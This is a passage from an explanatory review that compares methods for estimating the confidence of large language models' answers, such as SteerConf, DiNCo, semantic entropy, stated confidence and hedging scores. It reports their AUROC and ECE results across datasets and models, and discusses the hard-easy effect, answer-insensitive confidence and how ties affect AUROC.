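- SteerConf asks the same question with several prompts, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors, one for how steady the confidences are and one for how often the answers agree.
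- DiNCo also asks for the model's confidence in rival answers. If the model states 90% for its answer and 60% for a rival that contradicts it, the 0.9 becomes 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. DiNCo then averages this with self-consistency.

These are averages over the three free-text datasets and four models:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |
| Probability distribution, five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
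| Top-K, five samples | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| Step by step, five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Probability distribution, one answer | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Step by step, one answer | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Confidence in words, one answer | 0.698 | 0.254 |
| Agreement between reasoning steps | 0.698 | 0.283 |

The top four have nearly the same AUROC, but the probability-distribution prompt with five samples has clearly the lowest ECE. Even with a single answer, this prompt ranks answers slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs five samples in addition to the answer it scores.

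The ECE figures for semantic entropy and similar methods deserve less weight because these methods produce raw scores that aren't probabilities. The researchers had to convert them before computing ECE, so the figures depend partly on the conversion.

No method is best on every test. SteerConf has the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, and DiNCo has the highest on CoQA. SteerConf's ECE also varies widely. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time, but SteerConf's ECE was 0.44, so the average confidence it assigned was probably little above 50%. The researchers think GPT-5-mini reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

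SteerConf multiplies the model's average stated confidence by a steadiness factor and an agreement factor. Neither can exceed 1, so the result is never higher than the average. This helps when the model is overconfident, but it makes the estimates worse when the model is already cautious. For example, suppose five prompts give confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.8, the steadiness factor is 0.85 and the agreement factor is 0.8, so the final confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.54.

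Repeated sampling has a similar effect. On HotpotQA, where Qwen3-4B got about a quarter of the questions right, taking five step-by-step samples halved the ECE of its stated confidence, from 0.643 to 0.319. On CoQA, the same change raised GPT-5-mini's ECE from 0.010 to 0.108, because a few stray samples lowered its confidence in answers that were nearly always right. Asking once with the top-K prompt gave the lowest ECE on CoQA across the four models.

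The multiple-choice questions produced a different ranking. The best AUROCs were 0.858 for T3, which has the model argue for every option, and 0.856 for UF, which combines the spread of sampled answers with how firmly the model sticks to an option after that option's text is replaced with "all other options are wrong". Semantic entropy scored only 0.692, perhaps because models repeat TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions in every sample. The probability-distribution prompt with five samples again had the lowest ECE, at 0.060.

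### Eighty models and three methods

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared only three methods but tested them on 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and was instructed to hedge in words if it was unsure.

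The researchers took three scores from the same response. The first was the geometric mean of all the response's token probabilities. The second was the stated number. For the third, Llama 4 Maverick read the response with the number removed and rated how certain the wording sounded.

Tao and colleagues report that the hedging score was best on average, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. The results for individual models suggest a narrower conclusion. Each cell gives AUROC / ECE:

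| | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.570 / 0.579 | 0.526 / 0.663 | 0.763 / 0.356 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.486 / 0.606 | 0.495 / 0.677 | 0.760 / 0.341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.539 / 0.366 | 0.599 / 0.361 | 0.755 / 0.334 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.703 / 0.164 | 0.790 / 0.081 | 0.774 / 0.097 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.684 / 0.074 | 0.748 / 0.176 | 0.748 / 0.166 |
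| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | not available | 0.776 / 0.055 | 0.741 / 0.094 |

Hedging ranks answers much better than the stated number on the weak models, but on these three strong ones the stated number does at least as well. Tao and colleagues attribute the small models' high scores to the fact that these models often ignore the instructions or produce a muddled response. The judge tends to give such responses a low confidence, and many of them are wrong. The score then mostly measures whether a response is muddled, which is useful but has little to do with the model expressing doubt.

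The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also detect some wrong answers by itself, since it gets 79% of these questions right, although its prompt instructed it to consider only the wording. *A Systematic Evaluation*, which converted fixed phrases into numbers instead of using a judge, found confidence expressed in words to be among the weakest methods. Another caution is that the researchers had to discard 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

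The three scores were also compared with self-consistency over ten samples, on Qwen3 models only. For Qwen3-32B, self-consistency was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.705 and 0.218 for hedging. For Qwen3-0.6B, hedging ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.763 compared with 0.628 for self-consistency.

Tao and colleagues found that, with all three methods, Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC after post-training on human preferences than before it. This goes against a common worry, raised by Hu and colleagues, that such training can skew token probabilities. AUROC was also over 10% higher for questions on maths, physics, biology and health than for those on law, history, philosophy and psychology.

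### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues studied only stated confidence, in 11 commercial and open models, and preregistered their analyses. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

That gap hides errors in both directions. These are averages over the 11 models, calculated from the separate results:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
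|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% |
| School science (SciQ) | 91% | 96% |
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college admission test | 82% | 94% |

Accuracy differed by 37 percentage points between the hardest and easiest of these sets, but confidence differed by only 10. The models were therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Noise alone can produce it. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does.

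The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles and stated 86% confidence, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 97% and stated 82%.

These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables supply the true probability. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

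The researchers then measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with the best achievable score, and a slope of 1 means that confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the width of the range, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

Memorization may have helped DeepSeek-R1, because 71.5% of its responses showed strong signs that it had memorized the actual life tables. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only responses without such signs, though few of DeepSeek-R1's were left.

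Because of this effect, a ranking by ECE depends partly on how hard the test is. A method that only lowers confidence will look better on hard tests and worse on easy ones, as repeated sampling did on HotpotQA and CoQA respectively. Developers who choose a method by its ECE should therefore test it on questions about as hard as the ones their users ask.

### Token probabilities after written reasoning

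Michael and colleagues had also planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but found the comparison unfair when a model reasoned first, because reasoning that already names the answer raises that answer's token probability. Welch and colleagues found the same effect.

For the three models that provided token probabilities, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities did. This is weak evidence against token probabilities in general, because the reasoning had already made them unreliable. Tao and colleagues' token score has a different flaw: it averages over the explanation as well as the answer, so it partly measures how predictable the explanation's wording is. "Token probability" can refer to different measurements, and a poor result for one may not apply to the others.

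### Confidence that ignores the answer

A method can score well on all the usual measures without using the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show this with a simulation. Each question has its own chance of being answered correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model answers it ten times. The researchers compared four ways of assigning confidence:

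| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of each answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of success | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 0 or 1, with that chance of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second method has almost perfect calibration and a good AUROC, although it assigns the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

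The last two columns are Xia and colleagues' own measures. Stability is high if answers with the same meaning get similar confidences, and sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidences. Suppose we ask a model four times for the capital of Vanuatu. Three answers are Port Vila, with confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.84, and one is Honiara, with a confidence of 0.60.

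Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation within the largest group, here 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. Sensitivity is the average gap between the Port Vila answers and the Honiara answer, minus the average gap among the Port Vila answers. The first average is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.24)/3 = 0.28. The second is 0.03, counting each answer's zero gap with itself, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

A third measure, robustness, tests whether confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer doesn't. The researchers tried ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They applied all three measures to ten methods, 11 models and four datasets. These are some of the averages on SciQ:

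| | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Probe on hidden states at the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| External calibrator trained on right-or-wrong labels | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
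| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Rewording the instructions made little difference to any of these methods. This was a weak test, though, because the wordings barely differed and the researchers dropped cases where the answer changed. SteerConf's results with GPT-5-mini suggest that prompts that mention confidence can have a much larger effect.

Sensitivity was low throughout. Stated confidence scored 0.03, so the models stated almost the same confidence for a different answer to the same question. P(IK) scored zero because it uses only the question. P(IK) still ranked first when Xia and colleagues combined the rankings on all six measures, so even their broader evaluation can favour a method that doesn't use the answer.

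High sensitivity isn't always desirable either. Honiara and Suva are both wrong answers for the capital of Vanuatu, so an ideal method would give both a confidence near zero, but a method scores well on sensitivity only if the two values differ. The formula also doesn't account for which answer gets the higher confidence, so a method that favored the wrong answer could score just as well. Random zeros and ones scored 0.18 in the simulation, as high as P(True) on SciQ, though with much lower stability. Sensitivity is most useful as a warning when it is close to zero.

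Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling because their own measures compare several samples. They note that such methods could fail in the same way. For example, if two different answers each appear in three of ten samples, self-consistency gives both a confidence of 0.3.

### When many answers have the same confidence

AUROC usually counts a tie as half, which is equivalent to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines. If a method uses only a few different confidence values, the choice of rule for ties can decide which method scores highest.

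The random method in the simulation uses only two confidence values. It gives a confidence of 1 to two thirds of the correct answers and one third of the wrong ones, and the lower value to the rest. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one has the higher confidence with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two tie with probability 4/9, and the wrong one has the higher confidence with probability 1/9.

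| Rule for ties | Random 0 or 1 | The question's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a loss | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| A tie counts as half | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| A tie counts as a win | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Under the most generous rule for ties, the random method overtakes the one that uses the difficulty of each question. The rule doesn't affect the second method because its values almost never tie. Counting ties as half is fair because it gives the score a user would get on average by ordering tied answers at random. Curves of accuracy against the share of questions answered, like the one Tian and colleagues used, also need a rule for which tied answers come first.

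Ties between confidence scores are common. On LifeEval, four of the six ordinary chat models that Michael and colleagues tested always stated their confidence as a multiple of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Sampling also produces ties when there are few samples. In *A Systematic Evaluation*, semantic entropy had only seven possible values, because five answers can form groups in seven combinations of sizes, from all alike to all different.
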